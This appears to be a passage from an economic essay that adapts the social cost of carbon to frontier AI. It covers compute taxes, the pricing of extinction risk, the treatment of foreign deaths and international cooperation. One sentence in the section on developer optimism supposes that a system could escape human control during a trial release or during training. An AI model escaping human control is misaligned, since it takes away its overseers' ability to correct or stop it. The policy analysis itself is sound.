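The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) reports that US federal agencies have used such estimates since 2008, mainly to value the emissions cuts that new rules would bring, and that state governments have used them too.

The official value has changed with each president. It was $42 a tonne under Barack Obama, less than $5 in Donald Trump's first term and $190 under Joe Biden, as Lisa Friedman reported in The New York Times. Climate science changed far less over the same period. Trump's officials counted only damage inside the United States and used higher discount rates, while Biden's used lower rates and newer research on damage.

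The United States has had no official value since 2025. An executive order that January disbanded the group of agencies that maintained the estimate, and the White House's *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154 Entitled Unleashing American Energy* (2025) confirmed in May that a uniform figure was no longer federal policy. Agencies may now put a dollar value on climate damage only if a statute plainly requires it, as Chemnick reported in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* (2025). The official who wrote the guidance expected such cases to be "few to none", according to the National Law Review.

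The EPA soon followed the new policy. When it proposed in June 2025 to repeal carbon limits for power plants, its economic analysis gave no dollar value for the extra climate damage (Chemnick 2025, *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*). In February 2026 the administration revoked the 2009 "endangerment finding", which had obliged the government to regulate greenhouse gases. Tandon, Keating and colleagues expected several legal challenges (2026, *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?*). The EPA revoked the power-plant limits in September (Gross 2026, *Trump Doubles Down on Climate Denial With Plan to Repeal Power Plant*).

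Congress has never enacted a carbon tax, so the social cost of carbon has affected policy only through cost-benefit analyses that each administration can rewrite. A similar figure for AI would be just as easy to discard unless Congress wrote it into law.

### From a tonne of carbon to a unit of compute

Each step has a counterpart for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models:

| Step | Carbon dioxide | Frontier AI |
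|---|---|---|
| Unit | One tonne emitted | A fixed amount of computing power (compute) |
| Baseline | Population, income and emissions | AI development without the extra compute |
| Effect of one more unit | Slightly more warming each year | Slightly higher probability of each catastrophe |
| Damage | Deaths, crops, energy, flooding | Deaths in each catastrophe × value per death |
| Discounting | Decades to centuries of damage | Years until the catastrophe, and any future lives that count |

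The taxed unit has to be measurable by tax officials and rise with the danger. Faivre and Cen compare several candidates. A tax on tokens, the pieces of text that models process, would cover customers' use of AI but not the training of new models. A tax on purchases of data-centre compute would cover both, but companies could avoid it by building their own data centres, unless the government also taxed the compute they used internally. Faivre and Cen think thresholds based on a model's size or training compute are brittle, because companies can restructure to stay just below them. For harms that come from a model's mere existence, they would apply the tax close to production, which suggests taxing training compute.

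Even training compute is a loose measure of danger. As algorithms improve, developers can train a stronger model with the same compute, so the risk per unit changes from year to year. The tax would also fall on safety research, which lowers the risk. The government could exempt that research, but companies would then have a reason to relabel other work as safety research.

### An invented example

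Suppose that $10 billion of extra frontier compute raises the probability of extinction by one in a million. This risk and the others in this example are invented. If only Americans now alive count, extinction costs $3.4 quadrillion, so the compute has an external cost of $3.4 billion and the corrective tax is 34%. A developer that expected to earn more than $13.4 billion from the compute would still buy it.

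Lesser disasters add to the tax. If the same compute also added a 1 in 100,000 chance of a pandemic that killed 1% of Americans, the external cost would rise by $340 million. An added 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that killed 1,000 people would raise it by another $10 million. The tax would then be 37.5%, nearly all of it due to the risk of extinction.

Adding future lives has a much larger effect. With the totals calculated earlier for Americans, the tax for extinction alone becomes:

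| Extra risk per $10 billion | People now alive | Later people too, at 3% | Later people too, at 1% | Later people too, undiscounted for a million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 3.4% | 4.9% | 10% | 85,000% |
| 1 in 1 million | 34% | 49% | 103% | 850,000% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 340% | 490% | 1,030% | 8,500,000% |

With the figures in the last column, a 34% tax would be right if $10 billion of compute raised the risk by 1 in 25 billion. Nobody could detect a change that small, or even tell the three risks in the table apart.

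We can compare the invented risk of one in a million per $10 billion of frontier compute with people's estimates of the total risk. If developers spend $10 trillion over a decade and every $10 billion adds the same risk, the total is 0.1%. Someone who puts the total at 10%, a little below Hubinger's estimate, should want a tax of 3,400% even if only living Americans count, which would in effect be a ban. On the same assumptions, a tax between 5% and 100% is right only for people who put the total risk between about 0.015% and 0.3%. Most of the worried researchers' estimates are far above that range, and LeCun's would presumably be below it.

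### Where AI differs from carbon

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that every trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C. The amount of warming doesn't depend on who emits the gas or why. No similar physical law relates compute to the probability of extinction. A tax on compute would charge two companies the same amount for using the same number of chips, even if one trained a model to predict the shapes of proteins and the other trained a model to write its own successor.

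Carbon dioxide comes from millions of companies and households. A tax suits them because the government cannot know which of them could cut emissions cheaply, and a tax lets each decide how much to cut. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a regulator could inspect them all and write rules to fit. Having so few developers also makes a tax on some more likely to simply help the others. If a foreign company trained the model instead, most of the risk would remain and the government would collect nothing.

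The harm from AI may also come at a threshold. Suppose that companies carry out 100 training runs at $10 billion each. Ninety-nine are harmless, and one carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of extinction. The average risk is one in a million, so a uniform tax would be $3.4 billion per run. The company behind the dangerous run would pay only a hundredth of the run's $340 billion external cost. The tax would also stop some harmless runs that would have been worthwhile. A uniform tax makes sense only while nobody can tell which run is dangerous. Once tests can identify it, the government should stop that run and leave the others alone.

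Extinction can happen only once, so the risks from different developers overlap. If each of two companies has an independent 50% chance of causing extinction, the total risk is 75%. If either company withdrew, the risk would fall by only 25 points, so their two corrective taxes would together cover 50 points of a 75-point risk. Each company's tax falls as the other becomes more dangerous. At a risk of 1% each, the overlap is negligible. A more practical problem is that governments can correct a carbon tax as they observe the damage, but if an AI tax is too low, humanity might go extinct before anyone can correct it.

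AI also brings benefits that developers can't charge for, such as ideas that other researchers copy. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep only about 2% of the gains from new technology and that most of the rest goes to consumers. If $10 billion of compute brought other people $4 billion of benefits that the developer wasn't paid for, these would exceed the $3.4 billion of expected harm by $0.6 billion, and the right policy would be a 6% subsidy. A government would probably do better to support useful research and tax dangerous work separately, since the most useful systems aren't necessarily the most dangerous.

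### Pindyck's alternative to the models

Some economists doubt that the template works even for carbon. In *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013), Pindyck called the models used to estimate the social cost of carbon "close to useless" for policy. He objected that modellers choose some inputs arbitrarily, above all the discount rate, and that their damage functions have no basis in theory or data. He also objected that the models provide no information about the chance of a climate catastrophe, which he considers the main reason to act.

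Rennert and colleagues later answered part of this criticism by basing their damage functions on studies of deaths, harvests and energy use, but their estimate still leaves out most of the catastrophes that worry Pindyck. Extinction risk from AI consists entirely of catastrophic damage, the kind their estimate mostly omits.

Pindyck took a different approach in *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (2019). He asked experts how likely climate change was to cause various losses, including a fall of 20% or more in GDP, and how far the world would have to cut emissions to avert an extreme outcome. He then divided the expected loss by the required cut to get an average cost per tonne. This came to more than $200, but $80 to $100 when he removed outliers or kept only the experts most confident in their answers.

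The same method could give a figure for AI. Suppose experts put the risk of extinction at 1% and thought that giving up $2 trillion of frontier compute would remove it. The expected loss to living Americans is $34 trillion, so the average cost is $17 for each dollar of compute, a tax of 1,700%. AI researchers have often estimated the risk, but it is harder to estimate how much compute would have to be given up to remove it. Many would presumably reply that the risk depends on how developers use the compute, in which case no particular cut would remove it. The average is also a poor guide to the harm from one more dollar of compute. Because experts' estimates of the risk range from zero to well over 10%, the tax would depend largely on which outliers were dropped.

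### Losses from disasters that have not happened

Insurers price disasters, but they have no past AI catastrophes to work from. Insurance did not fully cover even Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

Terrorism posed a similar problem after the attacks of September 2001, and the US government set up a programme that pays most of the insured losses from a terrorist attack above a threshold. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose borrowing one part of it for AI, a yearly exercise in which the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers what it would cost. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider.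 All but the smallest insurers in the programme must reply, and at least 90% do. Carpenter and colleagues put the programme's outlays at only $4 million to $7 million a year.

Such an exercise would produce figures for disasters much smaller than extinction. In one modelled case, an attack on nuclear power plants caused more than $240 billion in losses, about 1/14,000 of the cost of losing every American. Insurers also estimate the claims they would have to pay, such as property damage and workers' medical bills. These claims are usually far below the value of a statistical life, so an economist would have to count the deaths separately.

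The Treasury asks insurers how much an attack would cost and does not need to know how likely it is, but a tax on AI risk requires both estimates. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one team write detailed scenarios of AI disasters and a separate group of underwriters estimate each one's yearly probability and loss. In one scenario, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and spreads it through subway cars that 5,000 people ride that morning. If a tenth of them died, the deaths would cost $5 billion at the standard $10 million per life. If the attack had a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected loss would be $50 million a year.

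Their case for the method is that analysts who look only at past events will underestimate the danger. If an imagined disaster happens λ times a year on average and costs ξ, and the analyst has a chance π of thinking of it anyway, the analyst's estimate is too low on average by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

A disaster with a 1% yearly chance and a cost of $500 billion has an expected loss of $5 billion a year. An analyst with a 20% chance of thinking of this disaster would underestimate the expected loss by $4 billion a year on average.

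In this model, the underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero, but nobody can check that for events that have never happened. Carpenter and colleagues hope that detailed stories will restrain exaggerated fears. Such stories could instead increase those fears, because people often judge a detailed story more likely than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less likely. The scenarios also must not overlap, or the total will include some losses twice. The mathematics treats catastrophes as events that recur, like storms, which suits cyberattacks better than extinction. To set a tax, officials would also need to estimate each probability with and without the extra compute, as climate economists estimate damages with and without an extra pulse of emissions.

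Financial markets might supply some of the probabilities. Buyers of a catastrophe bond earn extra interest but lose their money if a specified disaster occurs, so the extra interest reflects how likely they think the disaster is. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes using such bonds for AI risks too large for ordinary insurance. The bonds could not reveal the chance of extinction, because no investor would survive to bear the loss.

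### Developers who think the danger is small

A government cannot charge developers for extinction after it happens, so it has to estimate that risk in advance. For smaller disasters, it could instead charge developers for the harm they turn out to cause, but *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) shows that this can also fail, because developers may be more optimistic than everyone else.

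Suppose the public expects $3.4 billion of harm from a system, while its developer thinks harm is only a tenth as likely. The developer then expects to pay $340 million in damages. If the system would earn $1 billion, the developer releases it, although the public expects a net loss of $2.4 billion. Limited liability makes this worse by capping the damages the developer could owe.

A tax set in advance from the government's own estimate would stop this release. Guerreiro and colleagues find that such taxes still go wrong when a developer can first try out a system on a limited number of users. A developer who is confident of good results overvalues the trial and includes too many people. The government could correct this by taxing optimists more, but it cannot observe what developers believe, and they would all claim to be pessimists to lower their bills. A single rate would be too high for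 some developers and too low for others.

They propose that the regulator cap the size of the trial and then approve or forbid wider release based on the results. In their model, this gives the best outcome without anyone else knowing the developer's beliefs. A tax could achieve the same result only if it had a sudden jump, for example by confiscating all revenue from a developer who exceeded the cap. They contrast their result with later work by Gans, who found that taxes set in advance can be fully efficient. Unlike his model, theirs allows developers to hold private beliefs about the harm.

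The solution relies on trials that are informative and reversible. Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, which Guerreiro and colleagues cite as an example, could reveal much about cyberattacks. But a system capable of escaping human control might do so during the trial, or even earlier, during training. If a release can't be undone, the best policy in their model is to permit systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm to everyone and forbid the rest. A regulator who followed this rule would still have to estimate the harm, but only precisely enough to tell whether it exceeded the benefits.

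### Taxes that raise money

Faivre and Cen call catastrophic AI risk "inherently speculative" and do not propose a tax rate based on it. To address the dangers of large models, they suggest taxing profits above a normal level. This tax would take money from the companies that gain most from building such models, but it would do little directly to make AI safer, since a training run that was profitable before the tax would still be profitable after it.

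The revenue could still pay for oversight. Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology at least $55 million for AI research in 2026. If AI investment is about 1% of US GDP, or $310 billion a year, a 0.02% tax on it would raise more than that. Raising the $100 billion a year that Jones would spend on safety would take a 32% tax. That rate is unrelated to the 34% in the invented example. Faivre and Cen point out that a tax can pass the Senate with a simple majority, while most other AI laws would need 60 votes.

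A tax of 0.02% would hardly affect where companies build data centres, but a 32% tax would lead many to train their models abroad. Faivre and Cen note that countries could limit this relocation by adopting the tax together.

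## Whose deaths a national tax should count

An AI catastrophe could kill people in every country, but the 34% tax in the invented example counts only deaths in the United States. In cost-benefit analysis, a person has standing if the analyst counts that person's gains and losses. Giving foreigners standing would raise the tax to between 136% and 820%, depending on the price of a foreign death. Societies decide who has standing through their ethics and laws. Economists Gayer and Viscusi (2016) note in *Determining the Proper Scope of Climate Change Policy Benefits* that the principles of cost-benefit analysis probably cannot settle the question.

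### The price of a foreign death

About 4% of people live in the United States. If every death costs $10 million, extinction costs the world about 24 times as much as it costs the United States.

The US carbon estimates of the 2010s covered foreign deaths but priced them by what people in each country would pay for their own safety. Howard and Schwartz report in *Think Global* that saving ten lives on average was worth $90 million in the United States, $40 million in Canada and $0.9 million in India.

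If the value of a statistical life is proportional to income, the American share of the loss equals the American share of world output, about a quarter. The worldwide loss is then only about four times the American loss, and the average foreign death is valued at about $1.3 million.

But a death is no less bad for someone who can't pay much to avoid it. Equity weighting corrects for this by multiplying each person's losses by

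(American consumption ÷ the person's consumption)^θ

The weight on a person's VSL is how much more good an extra dollar does them than it does an American. If the VSL is proportional to income, someone with a tenth of American consumption has a VSL of $1 million. With θ at 1, the weight is 10, so their death counts for $10 million, the same as an American's.

If θ is 2, the weight is 100 and the poorer person's death counts for $100 million, ten times as much as an American's. This odd result comes from combining a θ of 2 with an income elasticity of 1. If the elasticity is also 2, the poorer person's VSL is $100,000 and the weighted value is $10 million, the same as an American's.

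| Treatment of foreign deaths | Loss from extinction | Tax in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Not counted | $3.4 quadrillion | 34% |
| Priced in proportion to income | $13.6 quadrillion | 136% |
| Priced like American deaths, or equity-weighted with θ at 1 | $82 quadrillion | 820% |

The US working group on the social cost of carbon rejected equity weights in 2010. It accepted that losing $500 may hurt more in a country where income per person is $2,000 than in one where it is $40,000, but objected that the costs of cutting emissions also hurt poor countries more. Gayer and Viscusi call this inconsistent, because the costs of an American regulation fall on Americans.

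The objection makes more sense for a tax that every country charges. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025) finds that allowing for global inequality raises the best uniform carbon price by only 15%. The effect is presumably small because poor countries would pay the tax as well as benefit from it. A worldwide AI tax could also delay medicines and growth in poor countries. An analyst who gives extra weight to deaths there should give extra weight to those losses too.

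### The changing scope of the US carbon figure

US administrations have switched the carbon figure between global and domestic damage three times since 2010. Before then, some agencies reported only domestic damage and others reported global damage as well. The Obama administration's working group chose the global figure. It estimated the American share of global damage at 7% to 10% using one climate model, and at 23% if damage is proportional to output. Gayer and Viscusi know of only one earlier US regulatory analysis that counted foreigners, a 1980 study of uranium mills that included the health of Canadians and Mexicans.

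In 2017 Donald Trump disbanded the group and withdrew its estimates, as the Congressional Research Service reports. Agencies then used domestic values of about $1 to $7 a tonne, depending partly on the discount rate. Joe Biden returned to the global figure in 2021, and Trump abandoned it again in January 2025. The Department of Transportation stopped using it nine days after Trump's order, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOT Halts Use of Social Cost of Carbon*. In May the White House told agencies to limit any consideration of greenhouse gases to domestic effects unless the law requires more.

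The general rules for regulatory analysis changed too. In the 2003 edition of Circular A-4, OMB tells agencies to focus on "citizens and residents of the United States" and to report any foreign effects separately. The 2023 edition also let agencies count effects on American strategic interests, on Americans abroad and, in some cases, on foreigners abroad, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4*. An agency whose main analysis was global still had to show domestic effects separately if it could. Since the 2003 edition is back in force, an agency assessing an AI rule today would base its main result on the $3.4 quadrillion and could report the foreign loss separately.

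Counting only the benefits to Americans can change whether a policy passes a cost-benefit test. In 2014 the EPA estimated that its proposed limits on power plants would bring $30 billion of climate benefits in 2030. Gayer and Viscusi put the American share at $2.1 billion to $6.9 billion, less than the $7.3 billion cost of complying. The proposal still passed the test because it would also have reduced other pollution. In 2015 the US Forest Service found new coal mines in Colorado acceptable if only climate damage to Americans counted, but thought it might be better not to allow them if damage to everyone counted.

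### The case for counting only Americans

Gayer and Viscusi base their argument on the law and on the consent of the people who pay. The Clean Air Act's stated purpose is to protect "the Nation's air resources", and Bill Clinton's 1993 executive order on regulation refers to the American people. When a Canadian mining company challenged the EPA's ban on asbestos, a federal appeals court ruled in 1991 that the agency did not have to consider effects outside the United States.

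Even so, the law probably allows a global count. Legal Planet's *The Social Cost of Carbon* (2018) argues that environmental statutes give the EPA discretion to consider foreign harm. Howard and Schwartz go further, citing a section of the Clean Air Act that covers pollution endangering other countries, provided those countries give the United States similar rights. In 2016 another appeals court accepted the global carbon figure in a rule on commercial refrigerators. In any case, these laws bind agencies, whereas Congress would have to pass an AI tax itself and could give it whatever scope it liked.

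The argument from consent is that Americans bear the cost of American policies, so the benefits should reflect what Americans would pay for. Gayer and Viscusi warn that counting everyone equally in every decision would move resources in ways voters do not want. Taken literally, equal counting would send much of the federal budget abroad, where a dollar often saves more lives. Howard and Schwartz call this slippery slope argument misleading because climate change is unusual in affecting every country, wherever the emissions come from. Extinction risk from AI is similarly unusual, since it threatens every country wherever the AI is built.

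The consent argument also applies better to aid than to harm. The United States leaves Nigerians no worse off if it declines to buy them mosquito nets, but American companies that expose Nigerians to an extra one-in-a-million risk of death do make them worse off, and Nigerians have not consented to that. *Climate Change Cosmopolitanism* (Sunstein, 2021) treats the choice of carbon figure as a question about what a nation owes to others it harms. A corrective tax also costs Americans less than the same amount of spending, because their government keeps the revenue. Their real loss is the value of the computing that companies give up.

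Gayer and Viscusi are more convincing when they insist on symmetry. An analyst who counts foreigners' deaths must also count what foreigners would gain from AI. Suppose Americans receive a quarter of the $4 billion of benefits that the developer in the earlier example could not charge for. Including these benefits lowers the right tax from 34% to 24% if only Americans count, and from 136% to 96% if everyone counts and the analyst prices deaths in proportion to income.

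### Spillovers, citizens abroad and altruism

Even a government that cares only about its own citizens has reasons to count deaths outside its borders. About 8 million Americans live abroad, and at $10 million each, their deaths would add $80 trillion to the loss. Including them raises the tax from 34% to 34.8%.

Foreign disasters can also hurt people at home. Howard and Schwartz give the example of the 2011 floods in Thailand, which raised electronics prices for Americans because Thailand was then the world's second-largest producer of hard drives. They also cite research finding that a 10% fall in Mexican crop yields could drive 2% of Mexico's population to emigrate, mostly to the United States. An AI-designed disease that killed a billion people abroad would do far more damage to American trade and security, even if no American caught it. These indirect harms would not add to the cost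 of extinction, because no one would be left to suffer them.

Americans may also care about foreigners for their own sake. Gayer and Viscusi distinguish this altruism from giving foreigners standing, which means counting everything foreigners would pay for their own safety. Without standing, the analyst counts only what Americans would pay to protect foreigners, which is usually much less. People spend far more on themselves than on charity, so Gayer and Viscusi would give benefits to foreigners a fractional weight.

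Nobody has measured how much Americans would pay to prevent a foreign death compared with an American one, but even a small fraction matters because there are 23 foreigners for every American. If Americans would pay 1% as much, the tax rises from 34% to 42%. If they would pay 10% as much, it rises to about 113%.

### When each country taxes only its own losses

If every country ignores the harm it does to others, all of them can end up worse off. *Which Social Cost of Carbon?* (Kotchen 2018) models countries that each gain from their own emissions and suffer from everyone's. A country that takes other countries' emissions as given does best by taxing its own emissions according to the damage they do at home. The world as a whole does best if every country's tax also counts the damage its emissions do abroad.

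Suppose the world consists of four equal countries, and each dollar spent on frontier compute causes 34 cents of expected harm in each country, or $1.36 worldwide. Without a tax, companies in each country would buy $100 billion of compute, and every ten percentage points of tax reduce that by $5 billion. If each country taxes only its own losses, at 34%, companies in the four countries buy a total of $332 billion of compute. If the countries cooperate and tax the worldwide harm, at 136%, the total falls to $128 billion.

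A country that raises its tax from 34% to 136% gives up computing worth $43 billion more than it costs. This spares the country $17 billion of expected harm and spares each of the others the same amount. Its gain or loss, compared with a world where everyone charges 34%, depends on what the others do:

| This country's tax | Others charge 34% | Others charge 136% |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | 0 | +$52 billion |
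| 136% | −$26 billion | +$26 billion |

Each country does better with the low tax whatever the others do, yet all four gain if they all charge the high one.

Kotchen shows that countries can sustain cooperation if they deal with each other repeatedly and respond to cheating by returning to low taxes. In this example, a country that cheats gains $26 billion once and then loses $26 billion in every later period. It gains nothing overall from cheating if it values each period at least half as much as the one before.

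This kind of cooperation works better for carbon emissions than for AI. A government that expects superintelligence to give it a permanent lead may not fear retaliation, because it expects to win before others can respond. A secret training run might also be harder to detect than a coal-fired power station.

Real countries also differ in what they would gain from an agreement. Kotchen puts the American share of a $40-a-tonne global carbon cost at $4.24. If every country moved from its own figure to $40, emissions would fall by 22% and the world would be better off. But China and South Africa would lose unless others compensated them, because cutting emissions would cost them more than the reduced warming would save them.

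In a simple version of Kotchen's model, where each country keeps its own tax revenue and purchases fall steadily as the tax rises, the uniform world tax a country would like best is

preferred tax = the country's own loss per dollar ÷ its share of the worldwide reduction

If the United States would suffer a quarter of the harm but make half of the reduction in compute, it prefers a world tax of 68%, half the cooperative rate. A country that would suffer the same harm but make a tenth of the reduction prefers 340%. Countries with few frontier developers therefore have a reason to demand stricter limits than the countries where most of them work.

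### How rivals respond

Kotchen also considers a country that expects others to react to what it does. Let γ be the number of dollars of compute that foreigners give up for each dollar the country gives up. The best national tax is then

tax = the country's own loss per dollar × (1 + γ)

Kotchen assumes that γ is positive, but the formula also works for development that moves abroad, which makes γ negative. If foreign compute is as dangerous as American compute, the 34% tax becomes:

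| Foreign response to each dollar Americans give up | γ | Best tax, counting only American deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Give up $3 | 3 | 136% |
| Give up $1 | 1 | 68% |
| No change | 0 | 34% |
| Add 50 cents | −0.5 | 17% |
| Add $1 | −1 | 0% |

Howard and Schwartz consider reciprocity the best reason for a global carbon figure. They estimate that foreign climate policies over five years prevented up to 24 billion tonnes of emissions and saved the United States $60 billion to $231 billion. This estimate does not show that American policy led other countries to act. Gayer and Viscusi point out that foreign governments might instead relax their efforts when the United States does more.

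For AI, reciprocity could justify a higher tax but probably not the full worldwide one. Americans suffer a quarter of the loss when the analyst prices deaths in proportion to income, so the full tax would require other countries to give up three dollars of compute for every dollar American companies give up (γ = 3). American companies do well over a quarter of the world's frontier training, so other countries have less than three dollars of compute to give up for every American dollar.

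Chevalier fears that other countries will benefit from expensive American safety research without paying for it. Asteroid defence is a discouraging precedent. By her estimate, the European Union spends about half as much per person on it as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing. She expects a worse response if the United States restrains AI development, because countries that need the immediate economic benefits more may do things that increase the risk.

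Free-riding on safety research does less damage than moving training runs abroad. If an American laboratory publishes a way to make models safer, a foreign developer who uses it without paying makes everyone safer. But if a tax moves a training run abroad, the risk remains and the United States can no longer inspect the work. If less careful foreign developers create twice as much risk per dollar of compute, an American tax increases the total danger once more than half of the compute lost in the United States moves abroad.

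A training run that moves abroad to avoid the tax endangers foreigners as much as before, so counting foreign deaths doesn't solve this problem. A government could instead charge the same tax on foreign models sold to its citizens, which would reduce the incentive to leave. Nordhaus has proposed a "climate club" whose members impose trade penalties on countries outside it, and countries that tax AI could do the same.

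### Sharing the cost of a trillion-dollar programme

Shulman and Thornley imagine a programme that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over a decade. On their cautious assumptions, that reduction is worth $646 billion to Americans. The programme therefore fails a cost-benefit test for the United States alone, but it would pass for a coalition of countries that split the cost.

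Two members, the United States and the European Union, could be enough. Chevalier notes that Europe's VSL estimates are about half of America's. The European Union has about 450 million people, so on Shulman and Thornley's other assumptions the programme is worth about $445 billion to it. Together the two would gain $1.09 trillion. If they divided the $1 trillion cost in proportion to their benefits, Americans would pay about $592 billion and Europeans about $408 billion, and each would pay less than they gained.

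Neither could free-ride on the other, because neither would pay for the whole programme alone. Japan and Brazil could still benefit from the extra safety without paying. Adding members would reduce each one's share, but would also make each more tempted to drop out and let the rest continue.

### What a domestic count already justifies

Leaving out foreigners can make a climate rule fail a cost-benefit test, but it matters less for extinction because the American loss alone is so large. If only Americans count, Jones's budget of 1% of GDP breaks even when a year's spending lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 11,000. If everyone counts, the break-even reduction is 1 in 44,000 with deaths valued in proportion to income, and 1 in 265,000 with every death valued at $10 million. Someone who thinks the money would lower the probability by more than 1 in 11,000 can support the budget without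 deciding whether foreigners count.

If the danger is great, counting foreigners' deaths makes little practical difference to a tax. For someone who puts the total risk of extinction at 10%, counting them would raise the tax from 3,400% to at least 13,600%, but either rate would in effect be a ban.

Smaller countries have much less reason to act alone. Suppose a $1 billion programme would lower the probability of extinction by one in a million. At $10 million per death, the programme is worth $3.4 billion to Americans but only $60 million to the 6 million people of Denmark. If governments counted only their own people, any country with fewer than 100 million inhabitants would reject the programme, although it would be worth $82 billion to the world.
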